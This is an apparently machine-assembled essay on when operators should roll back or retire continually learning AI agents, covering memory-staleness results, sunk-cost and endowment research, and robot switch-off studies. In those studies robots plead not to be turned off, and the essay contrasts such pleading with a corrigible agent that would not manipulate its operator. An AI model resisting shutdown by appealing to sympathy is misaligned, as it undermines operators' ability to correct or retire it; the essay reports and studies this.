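An agent that kept every memory did well until the facts reversed. It then succeeded on 21 percent of tasks, compared with 31 percent for an agent with no memory. A version that wiped its memory exactly when the facts changed reached 81 percent, and one that withdrew only the memories contradicted by new evidence reached 95 percent.

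Zhou and colleagues also give a condition for when this happens. Let ξ be the chance that the agent retrieves an outdated memory, η the chance that it then follows it, and *b* the benefit of the memories that are still correct. Keeping everything is worse than having no memory when

ξη > *b*

If an agent retrieves outdated notes half the time and follows them 80 percent of the time, its good notes must raise its success rate by at least 40 percentage points to make up for the outdated ones.

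These agents were simple scripted programs, so the percentages are weak evidence about commercial products, whose live models might detect that an old note no longer fits. Zhou and colleagues also tested a live model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, on changing facts. It answered 58 percent of questions correctly when its memory kept old and new versions side by side, and 89 percent when new facts replaced old ones. Outdated notes therefore lowered its accuracy, but the test had no version without memory, so it doesn't show that a wipe would have helped.

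In a more direct test of resets, *LongDS-Bench* (2026) gave agents long data-analysis tasks, reset their working environment once partway through, and compared their accuracy on the remaining steps with that of uninterrupted runs. Resets helped on tasks where the uninterrupted agent was doing badly and hurt where it was doing well. Some of this pattern would appear by chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks by accuracy on the same steps they then compared, so an unlucky uninterrupted run would make any reset look good. The agents also took fewer steps per request as the tasks went on, so they may have done less of the checking that could have caught their early errors.

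A single wrong note can keep an agent stuck. In one of Anthropic's *Pokémon* runs, Claude recorded the wrong location for a building and kept going in circles until an offline review compared the note with the original log and corrected it.

According to Voss (2026) in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, Romain Froger and colleagues studied longer sessions in *No Reset* by turning two existing benchmarks into sequences in which files, history and earlier mistakes carry over. Agents that did well on separate tasks became less reliable on these sequences, though Voss gives no figures for the drop. Training on whole sequences made them more reliable, so the problem may shrink as developers train for this kind of work.

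Most of the apparent benefit of a memory tool can also come from discarding old material. Anthropic reported a 39 percent improvement on an internal search test from combining a memory tool with automatic clearing of old material from the context window. *Agent memory* (Rijo, 2026) notes that clearing alone produced a 29 percent improvement. Adding the memory tool improved on that result by only about 8 percent.

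An operator therefore can't assume that R is positive. If a wiped copy does better on current work, a rollback may be worthwhile even without a fault. The test comparing the two has to be recent, because the memories of Zhou and colleagues' agents were valuable until the facts changed. It should also include rare but serious cases, because a wiped invoice agent might match the original on a typical day but lack a correction that matters once a year.

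Wiping the copy between tasks measures how far behind a fresh agent starts, but not how fast it catches up. To estimate R for a full wipe, the operator could wipe the copy once, let it keep learning, and add up how far behind it is on each task until it catches up. Starting the copy from a snapshot instead would give R for a rollback to that snapshot. Either measurement takes weeks, so it is better done routinely than in response to an urgent fault.

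### What the operator can rebuild

R falls if the operator keeps the records that an agent learned from. Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, gave an agent a complete plain-text log of its past and a simple search tool. The agent scored 95 to 97 percent on a recall test, while methods that summarised or discarded history scored at most 21 percent. A rolled-back agent with such a log could look up much of what it had lost, though it might also find the episodes from which it learned the fault.

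Many products don't keep raw records for long. Amazon's AgentCore Memory, for example, keeps them for 30 days by default, according to Rijo. An operator who finds a fault that predates the surviving records may have only the agent's own notes, which could be wrong in the same way as the agent.

Rebuilding from good records can also be difficult. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a year of one person's emails, meetings, contacts and tasks. An assistant had to work out facts such as who the person's important contacts were, defined by the number of recent one-off meetings. When such answers changed, four smaller models got at most 25 percent of the new ones right. Claude Sonnet 5.5, given every relevant record, got 92 percent right but used up to 44,000 tokens for a single answer. Ordinary programs that applied the definitions exactly got at least 91 percent right. An operator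 who stores such definitions as code can therefore rebuild the results with little computation, and has less reason to protect the agent's version.

Editing the memory avoids most of the loss if someone can find the bad entries. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) suggests that an operator loses little by removing a distorted memory. On questions that depended on one particular memory, a distorted version raised the failure rate of three models by 84 to 93 percentage points, compared with 93 to 99.5 points when the models had no memory at all.

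The larger risk is deleting the wrong entries. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a system that uses a language model to remove outdated facts. With glm-4.6, the system completely lost 1.3 percent of facts, and a model reading from the cleaned memory answered 98 percent of questions correctly. With a smaller model, wrong deletions reduced that accuracy to 81 percent. An operator comparing editing with a rollback should count such losses as a drawback of editing.

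A rollback of memory also leaves the agent's unfinished work in place. *SWE-Residual* (2026) tested coding agents that had to continue from work another agent had left behind. Qwen-3.8-Flash completed 51 percent of one set of tasks from a clean start, but 31 percent when it continued from another agent's work. On a second set, its success rate fell from 33 to 13 percent. A restored agent could have the same difficulty with files that its faulty version changed, so C should include cleaning up those files.

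### Switching costs and portable memory

Switching costs are the costs of moving from one product or supplier to another. They matter most when an operator retires an agent, because the operator loses only the learned state it cannot move to a successor.

Text memory appears to survive a change of model well. Xu and colleagues replaced the model that maintained the memory with one of similar size, a larger one and a smaller one. With each replacement, at least 97 percent of previously correct answers stayed correct. Most of the failures involved facts that depended on the person's own definitions, so those are the facts to check after a switch.

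Moving to another product can cause a fault that takes longer to notice. Xu and colleagues exported a memory along with records of what each entry depended on, and the imported copy performed as well as the original. Without those records, the copy detected no later changes, so it would have seemed fine on the first day and then become steadily more outdated. Operators who consider only whether they can export the text of the notes will therefore underestimate what they would lose by switching.

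Experience can also help agents other than the one that gathered it. *EpiCon* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared store of lessons that works with different models and agent frameworks. The store raised average scores across 11 benchmarks by 1.7 to 4.9 points compared with having no memory. Adding lessons from a second framework raised the first framework's scores by 2.1 to 3.2 points. These are modest gains, but an operator with such a store could retire any one agent without losing them.

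How easily an operator can move a memory depends partly on who stores it. With the tool described in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the notes stay on the operator's systems. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a hosted alternative that lets operators import and export memories and recover earlier versions. In both cases the operator can move the notes, along with any errors in them, but may have to rewrite the instructions for using them. In one of Anthropic's experiments, more explicit instructions raised an older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641, whereas stronger models often did better with broad goals.

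Learning stored in weights is much harder to move, but it may be worth more. Lorica describes an experiment in which a stronger model guided a small model's training. When two users shared the small model, its success on unseen puzzles rose from about 18 to 62 percent, partly because it learned to use the agent framework better. An operator can't copy that ability into a competitor's model, so retiring the agent would mean training a successor.

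## Experiments on sunk costs, ownership and effort

Measuring attachment, the amount A that an operator adds to replacement cost, requires experiments on people. Psychologists have run related experiments since the 1970s, with ski trips, aircraft and coffee mugs instead of AI agents. Most concern the sunk-cost effect, which Arkes and Blumer describe in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985) as a greater tendency to continue with something after putting money, effort or time into it.

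### The classic experiments

Barry Staw ran the founding experiment with business students in 1976. Each student played a finance executive at a company with falling profits and read ten years of figures for its two divisions. Some students chose one division to receive $10 million for research. They then learned how it did over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two. Other students made only the second decision, after a predecessor had made the first. Students gave the original division the most money when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly. This pattern became known as escalation of commitment.

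If this finding held for AI agents, the engineer who chose and taught a faulty agent would be the wrong person to decide whether to retire it. But it has replicated poorly. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the experiment with 365 people and found no escalation. Participants invested more in the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one other attempt, which had mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support.

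Arkes and Blumer studied how past spending itself affects decisions. In one experiment, students imagined running an airline company that was 90 percent of the way through a $10 million project to build a plane invisible to radar when a rival began selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10 percent of the money anyway. A second group read that the company had spent nothing so far and that an employee wanted to use its last $1 million to start building such a plane, and only 10 of 60 agreed.

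The two stories differ in more than past spending. The first group gets a complete $10 million plane by spending the last $1 million, while the second gets a plane that cost $1 million in total. Arkes and Blumer noticed this and raised the price in the second story to $10 million, and again 10 of 60 agreed. But the most important comparison is still missing, because nobody asked students who had spent nothing whether they would pay $1 million for a plane that was nearly finished. Some might have said yes even without a sunk cost to influence them.

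In another experiment, students imagined that they had bought nonrefundable tickets for two ski trips on the same weekend, one for $100 and one for $50, and that they expected to enjoy the $50 trip more. Of 61 students, 33 chose the $100 trip. Arkes and Blumer told another group that they had won a free trip and could choose between the same two destinations. In that group, 44 of 86 chose the $100 trip, so having paid seems to have made little difference. Students may have taken the higher price as a sign of quality, despite being told that the $50 trip would be more fun.

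Only one of the ten experiments tracked what people did after spending real money. Arkes and Blumer sold theatre season tickets to 60 customers, randomly assigning each to pay the full $15 or get a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, the full-price customers used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups didn't differ significantly. Even the first-half evidence is thin, because the final sample had only 54 people, the main analysis found no significant effect of price, and the first-half differences are significant only in one-sided tests.

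### Why people persist

Staw attributed this behavior to self-justification, because abandoning a failing project means admitting that choosing it was a mistake, while spending more lets people keep hoping they were right. Arkes and Blumer tested part of this explanation by retelling the airline story about someone else's company. The share who would finish the plane fell from 85 to 64 percent. Personal responsibility may therefore strengthen the effect, but most people recommended finishing the plane even when they had no decision of their own to justify. Arkes and Blumer found no difference in a similar comparison using the ski trips, and they drew no firm conclusion about responsibility.

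They preferred another explanation, that people don't want to seem wasteful. Students imagined that they had cooked two identical frozen dinners, one bought for $3 and one for $5, and that a friend had then cancelled. They could eat only one dinner and had to throw the other away. Sixty-six students had no preference, but 21 would eat the $5 dinner and only 2 the $3 dinner. This is a cleaner test than the airline story because the choice doesn't affect anything that happens later, though the mistake costs almost nothing.

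Zhu and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, repeated three later experiments by Arkes with 659 people. One concerned a company that had nearly finished developing a tent when a rival brought out a better one. The company could abandon the project and sell the material as scrap or to a roofer who would sew it into a tarpaulin, for $10,000 either way. When the alternative was scrap, 70 percent chose to finish the tent, compared with 60 percent when it was the roofer. Participants rated avoiding waste and getting value for money as their most important reasons.

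An operator might likewise find it easier to retire an agent if a successor will use its notes, even when the notes are worth little. But the two groups differed by only 10 percentage points, and a majority in both wanted to finish an inferior tent.

The other two experiments gave weaker support to the waste explanation. One asked whether a man who had turned down a discount on three films would be less likely to pay full price for the third. Participants tended to think so, but rated waste as the least important reason for their answer. The other offered tax software for $100, either at a sale price or after a rebate for handing in last year's version. The rebate made no significant difference, but it also did not make the purchase seem less wasteful, so this experiment was a poor test of the explanation.

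A third explanation comes from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, an account of choice under risk. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose a firm has spent $90,000 trying unsuccessfully to teach an agent to settle billing disputes. Spending another $10,000 would give the agent a 7 percent chance of working and earning back the full $100,000. On average, the firm would get back $7,000 for that $10,000, so it should stop.

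Suppose the manager feels losses in proportion to their square root, an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple. In thousands of dollars, stopping means a certain loss of 90, which hurts by √90, or about 9.5. Continuing means a 93 percent chance of losing 100, which hurts by 10, and a 7 percent chance of losing nothing. The expected pain of continuing is 9.3, so the manager continues. The manager would refuse the same gamble before spending anything, because the first $10,000 of loss hurts far more than the last. According to prospect theory, people also find certain losses especially hard to accept, and stopping makes the loss certain.

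People may also want to finish what they have started. In many sunk-cost stories, including the one about the plane, a company that has spent more is also closer to finishing, so the experiment can't separate the effect of money spent from the effect of being nearly done. A continually learning agent is never finished, so if nearness to completion explains much of the plane result, that result overstates how strongly people would resist giving up an agent. The exception would be an agent in training for a definite goal, such as passing a test that allows it to work unsupervised.

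These explanations can all be true at once. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis of more than 35 years of research on escalation, examines sunk costs as one of many possible causes.

Past investment can also change what people believe. When Arkes and Blumer asked students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success, those whose company had already invested gave an average of 41 out of 100, and the others gave 34. An attached operator may therefore never think of adding anything to R, but instead overestimate what the agent will learn next or underestimate the harm H from its fault. To others, this would look like an honest disagreement about the facts.

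### How large the effect is

Researchers compare such experiments using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If *d* is 0.5 and responses follow a bell curve, a random person with sunk costs will lean more toward continuing than a random person without them about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if sunk costs had no effect.

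Pooling 100 results from studies published between 1976 and 2013 gives an average *d* of 0.50. The results vary much more than chance alone would produce, so this average is a poor guide to any particular situation. Part of the variation may come from mixing two kinds of decision:

| | Using something already paid for | Investing further |
|---|---|---|
| Typical example | Going to a play because the ticket was expensive | Spending more on a failing research project |
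| When the benefit comes | Immediately, with no new investment | Only if the project succeeds |
| Average *d* | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| As time passes | The effect weakens | The effect grows |
| With an AI agent | Continuing to run it | Continuing to teach it |

The difference between 0.58 and 0.44 is not statistically significant, but the two effects change differently over time. People gradually stop thinking about a payment, as the theatre customers seem to have done after about six months. In a long project, they keep adding to the investment and to the number of earlier decisions they would have to disown. The studies can't separate the passage of time from extra spending, so the effect's growth in long projects may come from the spending itself.

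Running an agent that already does useful work resembles using a ticket. If a company paid $30,000 to set the agent up, that payment should influence the company less each month. But staff who spend every Friday correcting an agent, hoping that it will eventually handle disputes, keep investing effort in a benefit they don't yet have, so their reluctance to roll it back could grow. Continual learning combines the two situations, because ordinary use produces corrections and each correction is a small new investment. The teaching may therefore make operators more reluctant to roll the agent back even as the original payment matters less to them.

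A *d* of 0.50 is measured in standard deviations, so it has to be converted to money before it can be used in the correction rule H > R + A. Suppose an agent's true replacement cost is $40,000 and unattached operators' estimates of it have a standard deviation of $20,000. A shift of half a standard deviation would then make A $10,000. If the standard deviation were only $5,000, A would be $2,500. No known study has measured the spread of these estimates for AI agents.

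Training in economics seems to do little to reduce the sunk cost effect. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to students in an economics class that had covered sunk costs, and 33 percent chose the expensive trip, compared with 36 percent of psychology students who had never taken economics. The pooled studies also found no significant benefit from familiarity with economic reasoning.

Experience in the business itself may help more. In one experiment on oil exploration, people who knew the field showed no sunk-cost effect. The evidence on professionals is limited, though. Only three of the pooled results on further investment came from non-students familiar with economic decisions. Non-students also tended to show smaller effects, so student samples may exaggerate how attached a company's staff would be. In two more recent experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher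 and Kuester found that the effect of an earlier mistake on later escalation depended on whether the manager had persisted with a failing project or given up too early on a promising one.

### Time as an investment

Much of what people invest in an agent is the time they spend explaining their preferences, checking its work and correcting its mistakes. In 2001 Dilip Soman reported that sunk time influences people less than sunk money, perhaps because they find time harder to keep account of. *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (Petrov, Chan and colleagues, 2023) repeated three of Soman's experiments with 821 American adults.

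In one experiment, participants imagined choosing between a rock concert they would enjoy more and a play whose ticket they had spent more money or time to get. The play was chosen by 48 percent of those who had spent money, compared with 13 percent of those who had spent time. This difference was in the same direction as in Soman's original study, but smaller.

Another experiment asked participants which invention they would complete for a competition, a rocket engine or a solar-powered pump. Finishing either would take the same resources, but last year's winner had also worked on a rocket engine. Some participants read that they had already put substantial time or money into the engine, while others had invested nothing. Here the replication contradicted Soman, because sunk time had a clear effect, at least as large as that of money.

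| Choice | Original result | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Play over concert: more money spent on it / more time spent on it | 62% / 5% | 48% / 13% |
| Rocket engine: money already spent / none spent | 55% / 24% | 31% / 11% |
| Rocket engine: time already spent / none spent | 20% / 19% | 35% / 7% |
| Finish the tent: material sold as scrap / material reused | 88% / 66% | 70% / 60% |
| Buy tax software: no rebate / rebate | 12% / 38% | 61% / 65% |

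The first three rows come from Petrov and colleagues' replication, and the last two from Zhu and Feldman's. One way to reconcile the results on time is that people know they have invested time but pay little attention to how much. An operator may then feel bound by months of teaching without knowing whether it took 50 hours or 200, and careful records wouldn't necessarily strengthen that feeling. Soman found that teaching people to think of time more like money strengthened the sunk-cost effect, but Petrov and colleagues found no such change when participants read a passage on the subject.

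The evidence that mental effort creates attachment is weaker. One set of experiments seemed to show that people stick with a choice after putting mental effort into it, but several direct attempts to replicate the result failed. If effort alone doesn't create attachment, an operator who struggled to teach an agent may be no more attached to it than one who found it easy.

### Evidence from real behaviour

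Most of these participants risked nothing, because the planes, tents and rocket engines were imaginary. In a made-up scenario, a researcher can specify that two options differ only in past spending, but people may choose differently there than they would at work.

Field evidence is mixed. In Zambia, researchers sold households a water-purification product at different prices and found no evidence that those who paid more used it more. The product could be stored, which may have weakened any pressure to use it promptly. In a treasure-hunting computer game, players paid to sail to an island and then decided how long to keep digging. Most ignored the cost of the voyage, which is the rational choice in economic theory.

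*Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) reports a stronger effect in a lottery experiment. Participants earned a lottery by doing a real task, and could then exchange it for one that was better by any reasonable standard. Most did, but 23 percent kept the first lottery. This is closer to an operator's choice than the story about the plane, because participants had worked for what they had and could replace it immediately.

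*Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* (Li and Feldman, 2025) used hypothetical questions to test some of the economist Richard Thaler's predictions, with about 500 people answering each. Thirty-two percent of participants thought a family would go to a basketball game despite bad weather if it had paid $40 for the tickets, compared with 14 percent if friends had given it the tickets. But 76 percent said they would stop playing tennis because of a painful elbow, even after paying $300 for a club membership. Sunk costs seem to influence people less when continuing hurts. Operators may likewise tolerate a fault that harms customers more readily than one that disrupts their own work.

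Li and Feldman also asked about uncomfortable shoes. Participants expected to keep an expensive pair longer before throwing it away, but not to wear it more often. The difference between keeping and using is important for AI agents, because an operator who can't bear to delete an old agent's files may still switch it off promptly. Storing the files costs money and they might leak, but the agent can't repeat its mistakes while it isn't running.

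### When honouring a sunk cost makes sense

Persisting is not always an error. Arkes and Blumer discuss someone who has waited a long time for a bus and wonders whether to take a taxi. The time is gone either way, but if buses are regular, a long wait means the next one is probably close. Similarly, months of teaching may be evidence that an agent is about to become reliable, or equally that it never will, so the operator has to look at its recent progress.

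Persistence can also earn trust. In three preregistered experiments with 3,888 people, observers saw decision makers who escalated their commitment as more trustworthy and entrusted them with 29 percent more money. This trust had some basis, since those who escalated later returned 15 percent more than those who cut their losses. Customers may likewise be reluctant to build on a software firm's agents if it retires them at the first sign of trouble. The lost business would be a future cost, so it belongs in the calculation even though it isn't part of the learned state.

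Some people use sunk costs to control their own behaviour, for example by buying an annual gym membership in the hope that the payment will make them go. Similarly, a manager who knows that the first weeks of teaching an agent will be discouraging could commit a team to three months of it. This is sensible when the main danger is giving up too soon, but not once someone has found a serious fault in the agent.

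A more basic complication with AI agents is that past investment usually affects future value. In the story about the ski trips, the price has no bearing on how much the skier will enjoy either trip, but an agent that someone has taught for a year tends to know more than one taught for a week. If the operator who taught for a year is more reluctant to wipe the agent, R may explain all of the difference. A fair test would give two groups identical agents with identical memories and let only one group believe that it had done the teaching. Any difference in when the groups agreed to a rollback would then measure A.

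### Owning something and building it

Ownership may create attachment even without past spending. The endowment effect is the tendency to demand more to give something up than one would pay to get it. In 1990 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler reported giving coffee mugs to some students and asking the lowest price they would accept, which had a median of $7.12. Students without a mug would pay a median of $2.87. A third group could choose between a mug and cash, and on average treated the mug as worth about $3.12. The buyers and choosers valued the mug at nearly the same amount, so the gap came mainly from the owners' reluctance to part with theirs.

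Owners in such experiments often ask for about twice what buyers offer, which is the ratio used for the attached manager in the earlier wholesaler example. The ratio is a rough guide because the gap varies with the people and the object. In a 2003 study of sports-card markets, John List found that experienced traders showed little or no endowment effect. A company that replaces agents every few months may likewise show less of the effect than one that has run a single agent for years.

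The gap between buying and selling prices lasts longer for unique goods. In 1994 Jason Shogren and colleagues held repeated auctions and found that the two prices converged for mugs and candy bars, which are easy to replace, but not for a reduction in the risk of food poisoning, which has no close substitute. An agent with a year of its own memories is closer to the second case. But a large gap for a unique object need not be a bias, because someone who gives it up can't buy another and so loses more than someone who sells a mug. An operator who asks a high price for a unique agent may therefore be reporting a high R.

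Ronayne and colleagues attribute only about a third of the sunk-cost effect in their lottery experiment to ownership (the endowment effect). If that share applies to the 23 percent of participants who kept the worse lottery, ownership accounts for about 8 percentage points and something else, possibly effort, accounts for the other 15.

The pride people take in what they have made could be part of the rest. Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely named this the IKEA effect in 2012. People who had assembled a plain storage box bid an average of 78 cents to keep it, while others bid 48 cents for an identical box that came assembled. In another experiment, people bid more when they had completed the work. Those who had finished a box bid $1.46, while those whom the researchers had stopped just short of finishing bid 59 cents.

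A team that spends months correcting an agent that never becomes reliable may feel little attachment to it. The risk is greater with an agent that has learned to do its job well but has a serious fault. Its operators have a success to be proud of and rarely see the fault that would justify retiring it.

How much of the effort comes from the operator also matters. The people in these experiments folded and fastened the boxes themselves, but agents such as Claude Code write many of their own notes, so their operators may feel more like owners than builders. Experiments in which people assemble a robot are closer to the case of an AI agent, though a robot also has a body and often a face.

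### When an AI makes the decision

An organisation with thousands of agents may let another AI decide which ones to roll back or retire. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested whether a language model escalates commitment as people sometimes do. They ran 6,500 trials with OpenAI's o4-mini, starting with a version of Staw's experiment.

The model, o4-mini, did the opposite of what Staw had reported. It gave a failing division an average of $4.65 million of the next $20 million when it had chosen that division itself, and $5.18 million when a predecessor had. Divisions that had done well received about $14 million, whoever had chosen them. In another experiment, o4-mini advised a vice president who wanted to put more money into a failing division, and supported the plan in none of 500 trials.

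Results were different when two copies of the model discussed the decision. The pair escalated in 46 percent of trials when one copy decided and the other advised, and in 99 percent when the two were equals. However, the reported figures are inconsistent. The average share of money for one division is 0.46 in the first arrangement and 0.99 in the second. With almost equal numbers of trials in each, the overall average should be about 0.73, but the paper gives 0.49. The comparison needs repeating before anyone treats it as a serious warning against leaving such decisions to a committee of agents.

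In the last experiment, o4-mini played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years. The executive owned stock options tied to that division, feared losing the job, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. On average, the model gave the division 69 percent of a $50 million budget. Barkett and colleagues interpret this as escalation driven by identity, but they had no comparison group without the personal history. The stock options also gave the executive a selfish reason to fund the division, regardless of how much had already been invested in it.

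These results come from a single model released in 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. They suggest that a model that ignores sunk costs in a short, impersonal task may still be influenced by them in a task with a long history. An AI supervisor that also learns continually would accumulate such a history. It might remember selecting an agent, defending it to managers and approving its work for a year, so an operator would need to test the supervisor with those memories as well as fresh from the developer.

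## Studies of people who build, use and switch off robots

In several experiments, a person works with a robot for a few minutes and then has the chance to switch it off. This is closer to an operator's decision than a story about an unfinished plane, because the machine responds to the person and the off switch is real. The experiments also come close to isolating attachment, because the participants will never use the robot again and its replacement cost R is therefore about zero for them. Any reluctance to switch it off could come from attachment, but also from surprise, politeness or confusion about what the experimenter wants.

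### Switching off a robot

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues had people play Mastermind, a code-breaking game, for eight minutes, each teamed with a small robot with a movable face. The robot suggested clever moves to some players and poor ones to others, and its manner was either agreeable or pushy. The researchers warned every player in writing that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever. After the game, an experimenter told the player over a walkie-talkie to turn the robot off with a dial, and the robot immediately began pleading to stay on.

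All 38 players in the final analysis switched the robot off. They took 34.5 seconds on average when it had been clever and agreeable, and 11.8 seconds when it had been neither. The other two groups took about 15 and 18 seconds. Each group had only 8 or 11 people, and the times include however long players spent listening to the robot's pleas before they turned the dial fully to the off position. Players enjoyed the game more with the robot that made poor suggestions, but they switched that robot off sooner.

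Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...*, independently varied a robot's manner and whether it objected to being switched off. Their 85 participants, mostly students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week and answering questions such as "pizza or pasta?" With half of them, the robot joked and talked about itself. With the others, it politely recorded each answer and moved on. An experimenter then said over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot begged about half the participants not to and said it was scared.

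When the robot objected, 13 of 43 people left it on. When it stayed silent, only 1 of 42 did. Its earlier manner made no significant difference to this choice, but it did affect how long people took to reach for the switch:

| Robot's earlier manner | Average hesitation, no objection | Average hesitation, objection |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 5.1 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| Functional | 4.3 seconds | 14.4 seconds |

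Horstmann and colleagues had expected people to hesitate longest over the friendly robot. They suggest that an emotional outburst from a purely functional robot clashed with people's impression of it, and that people needed time to make sense of the outburst. If so, people delayed more from puzzlement than from affection. Times in that group also varied so widely that a few very slow people may have raised the average considerably, and the times exclude everyone who never tried to switch the robot off. The friendly manner made people like the robot more, which raised their stress afterwards, but liking had no detectable effect on how long they took.

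Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they did not want to act against its will. Three said they had thought the choice was theirs. They lost nothing by leaving it on, and nobody had told them to switch it off.

Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, removed that ambiguity by telling 106 students in advance to switch Nao off once they had finished a task with it. As each student moved to do so, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." Thirty-five of the students left it on.

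Őrsi and colleagues describe these students as complying with the robot's request, which overstates the result. The 35 include people who told the experimenter that they didn't know what to do. The experimenter then assured them that switching the robot off would not harm it, and they all eventually switched it off. The experiment therefore shows a delay that brief reassurance could end, which is much less serious than a refusal.

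The study also tested whether authority over the robot makes people more willing to switch it off despite its plea. Some students supervised the robot as it crossed a board, some took turns with it as equals, and some only talked to it about an imaginary route. Between 28 and 36 percent of each group left the robot on. The differences were not significant, but with about 35 students per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Supervisors did decide faster when they overrode the plea, and more slowly when they gave in to it. Students who felt more tension at the plea were more likely to leave the robot on, and those with more negative attitudes toward robots were more likely to switch it off. Őrsi and colleagues found these last two patterns only after trying several combinations of predictors, so the results need to be replicated.

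In the one experiment that included a silent robot, almost everyone switched it off. With 42 people, though, the true share who would leave it on could still be as high as about 13 percent. A corrigible agent, as Soares and colleagues define it, would not manipulate its operator and so would not plead to stay on. The findings therefore apply more to agents that resist shutdown by appealing to sympathy than to quiet, useful agents whose operators have grown fond of them.

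People can find it unpleasant to shut down a robot even if it never speaks. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes beside an industrial robot arm, which moved as if it were following their work. A researcher then asked them to switch the arm off to prevent overheating. For half of the students, the button cut all the motors at once, as in a normal robot shutdown. For the others, the arm slowly folded inward before shutting down.

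Seventeen of the 20 students who saw the robot arm shut down normally described the shutdown negatively, with words such as "dying" and "lifeless", compared with 3 of the 20 who saw the arm fold. Both groups had the same experience with the arm until its last few seconds, so much of the distress came from how the shutdown looked and little from any earlier bond. Oberlender and Erel measured what people said about the shutdown, not hesitation or refusal.

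Talk of death is weak evidence of a personal bond. Oberlender and Erel also describe reactions on Twitter after vandals destroyed hitchBOT, a talking robot that travelled by hitchhiking. Some people called the destruction murder, though most of them had presumably never met the robot.

### Building a robot and working in a team with it

People who assemble a plain box will pay more to keep it, and something similar happens with robots. *Self extension into robots* (Groom, 2010) reports an experiment in which 56 people each assembled a robot. Some then operated the robot they had built, and others operated an identical one they had not built. People who operated their own robot had more positive feelings and showed more self extension, which is the degree to which people treat an object as part of themselves.

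Both groups had done the same work and learned the same things about the robot, and the machines were interchangeable, so the difference has to come from the history of the particular machine. An engineer who has taught an agent might likewise care more about it than about a perfect copy, although assembling a robot is quick and teaching an agent can take months.

People also treated a car-shaped robot as part of themselves more readily than a humanoid one. In a second experiment, with 96 people, an autonomous robot produced more self extension than one that people controlled remotely. This slightly surprising result suggests that an AI agent that works largely on its own could still feel like an extension of its operator.

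*Emotional Attachment, Performance, and Viability in Teams* (You and Robert, 2017) examined whether such a bond helps people work. The study had 57 teams, each with two people and two remote-controlled Lego robots. The first robot had to carry five water bottles around obstacles to a halfway point, where the second picked them up. In some teams, each person first spent about eight and a half minutes building and attaching their robot's head. In some, the members chose a team name, put on matching jerseys, and dressed their robots in baby clothes printed with the university's name.

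Both measures increased emotional attachment, which You and Robert gauged with statements such as "This robot is dear to me." Attachment still averaged only 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. Teams that were more attached finished faster and were keener to keep working together. You and Robert conclude that attachment improves performance and advise managers to encourage it.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Participants rated their attachment after seeing their finishing time, so a good result may have made them fonder of the robot. Building a robot's head increased attachment but had no correlation with speed. This doesn't refute the conclusion, because if building affected speed only through attachment, the expected correlation would be about 0.1, too small to detect with 57 teams. Team names and uniforms had a correlation of 0.33 with speed, about twice what attachment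 could explain, so team spirit probably helped directly.

If attachment does make people work better, an operator has a reason to tolerate some of it. You and Robert warn that the bond could become too strong and make it harder to work with a different robot. They suggest rotating robots between teams and making them look less like people or pets. But in Groom's study, people treated the less human-looking robot as part of themselves, which can also make a machine hard to give up. A plainer design might therefore weaken people's attachment to a robot as a companion while strengthening their attachment to it as part of themselves.

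### Operators and owners outside the laboratory

Unlike students in a ten-minute session, military bomb-disposal teams depend on their robots. For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 US personnel who use remotely operated robots to inspect and disarm explosives. Some of them attributed human traits to the robots but didn't expect from them what they expected from a human teammate. According to PBS's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield*, they described being angry at losing an important tool, but would then add "poor little guy" or say they had held a funeral for the robot.

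The University of Washington's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield* reports that the soldiers also said attachment didn't affect their performance. But Carpenter told PBS that emotional attachment will affect decisions, and she worried that someone might hesitate to send a robot into danger. This was a prediction, because her interviews recorded what people said about their work, not their decisions.

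The soldiers' account is plausible because a person may have to approach the bomb if they spare the robot. In the correction rule H > R + A, the harm H from holding the robot back therefore includes a possible human death, which no ordinary fondness for a machine would outweigh. Their training also helps them set their emotions aside, and several described doing so during a mission and feeling the stress only afterwards. They also have to explain a procedure to their teammates before attempting it, so anyone who wanted to protect a robot out of sympathy would probably have to justify that to the team.

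But people who take pride in professional detachment may not notice, or admit, that sentiment has influenced them. The interviews are also a poor guide to how a company's staff would treat a faulty AI agent. Those staff rarely have comparable training, and a fault often harms customers rather than the staff themselves, so an attachment too weak to affect a bomb-disposal team could still delay a rollback in an office.

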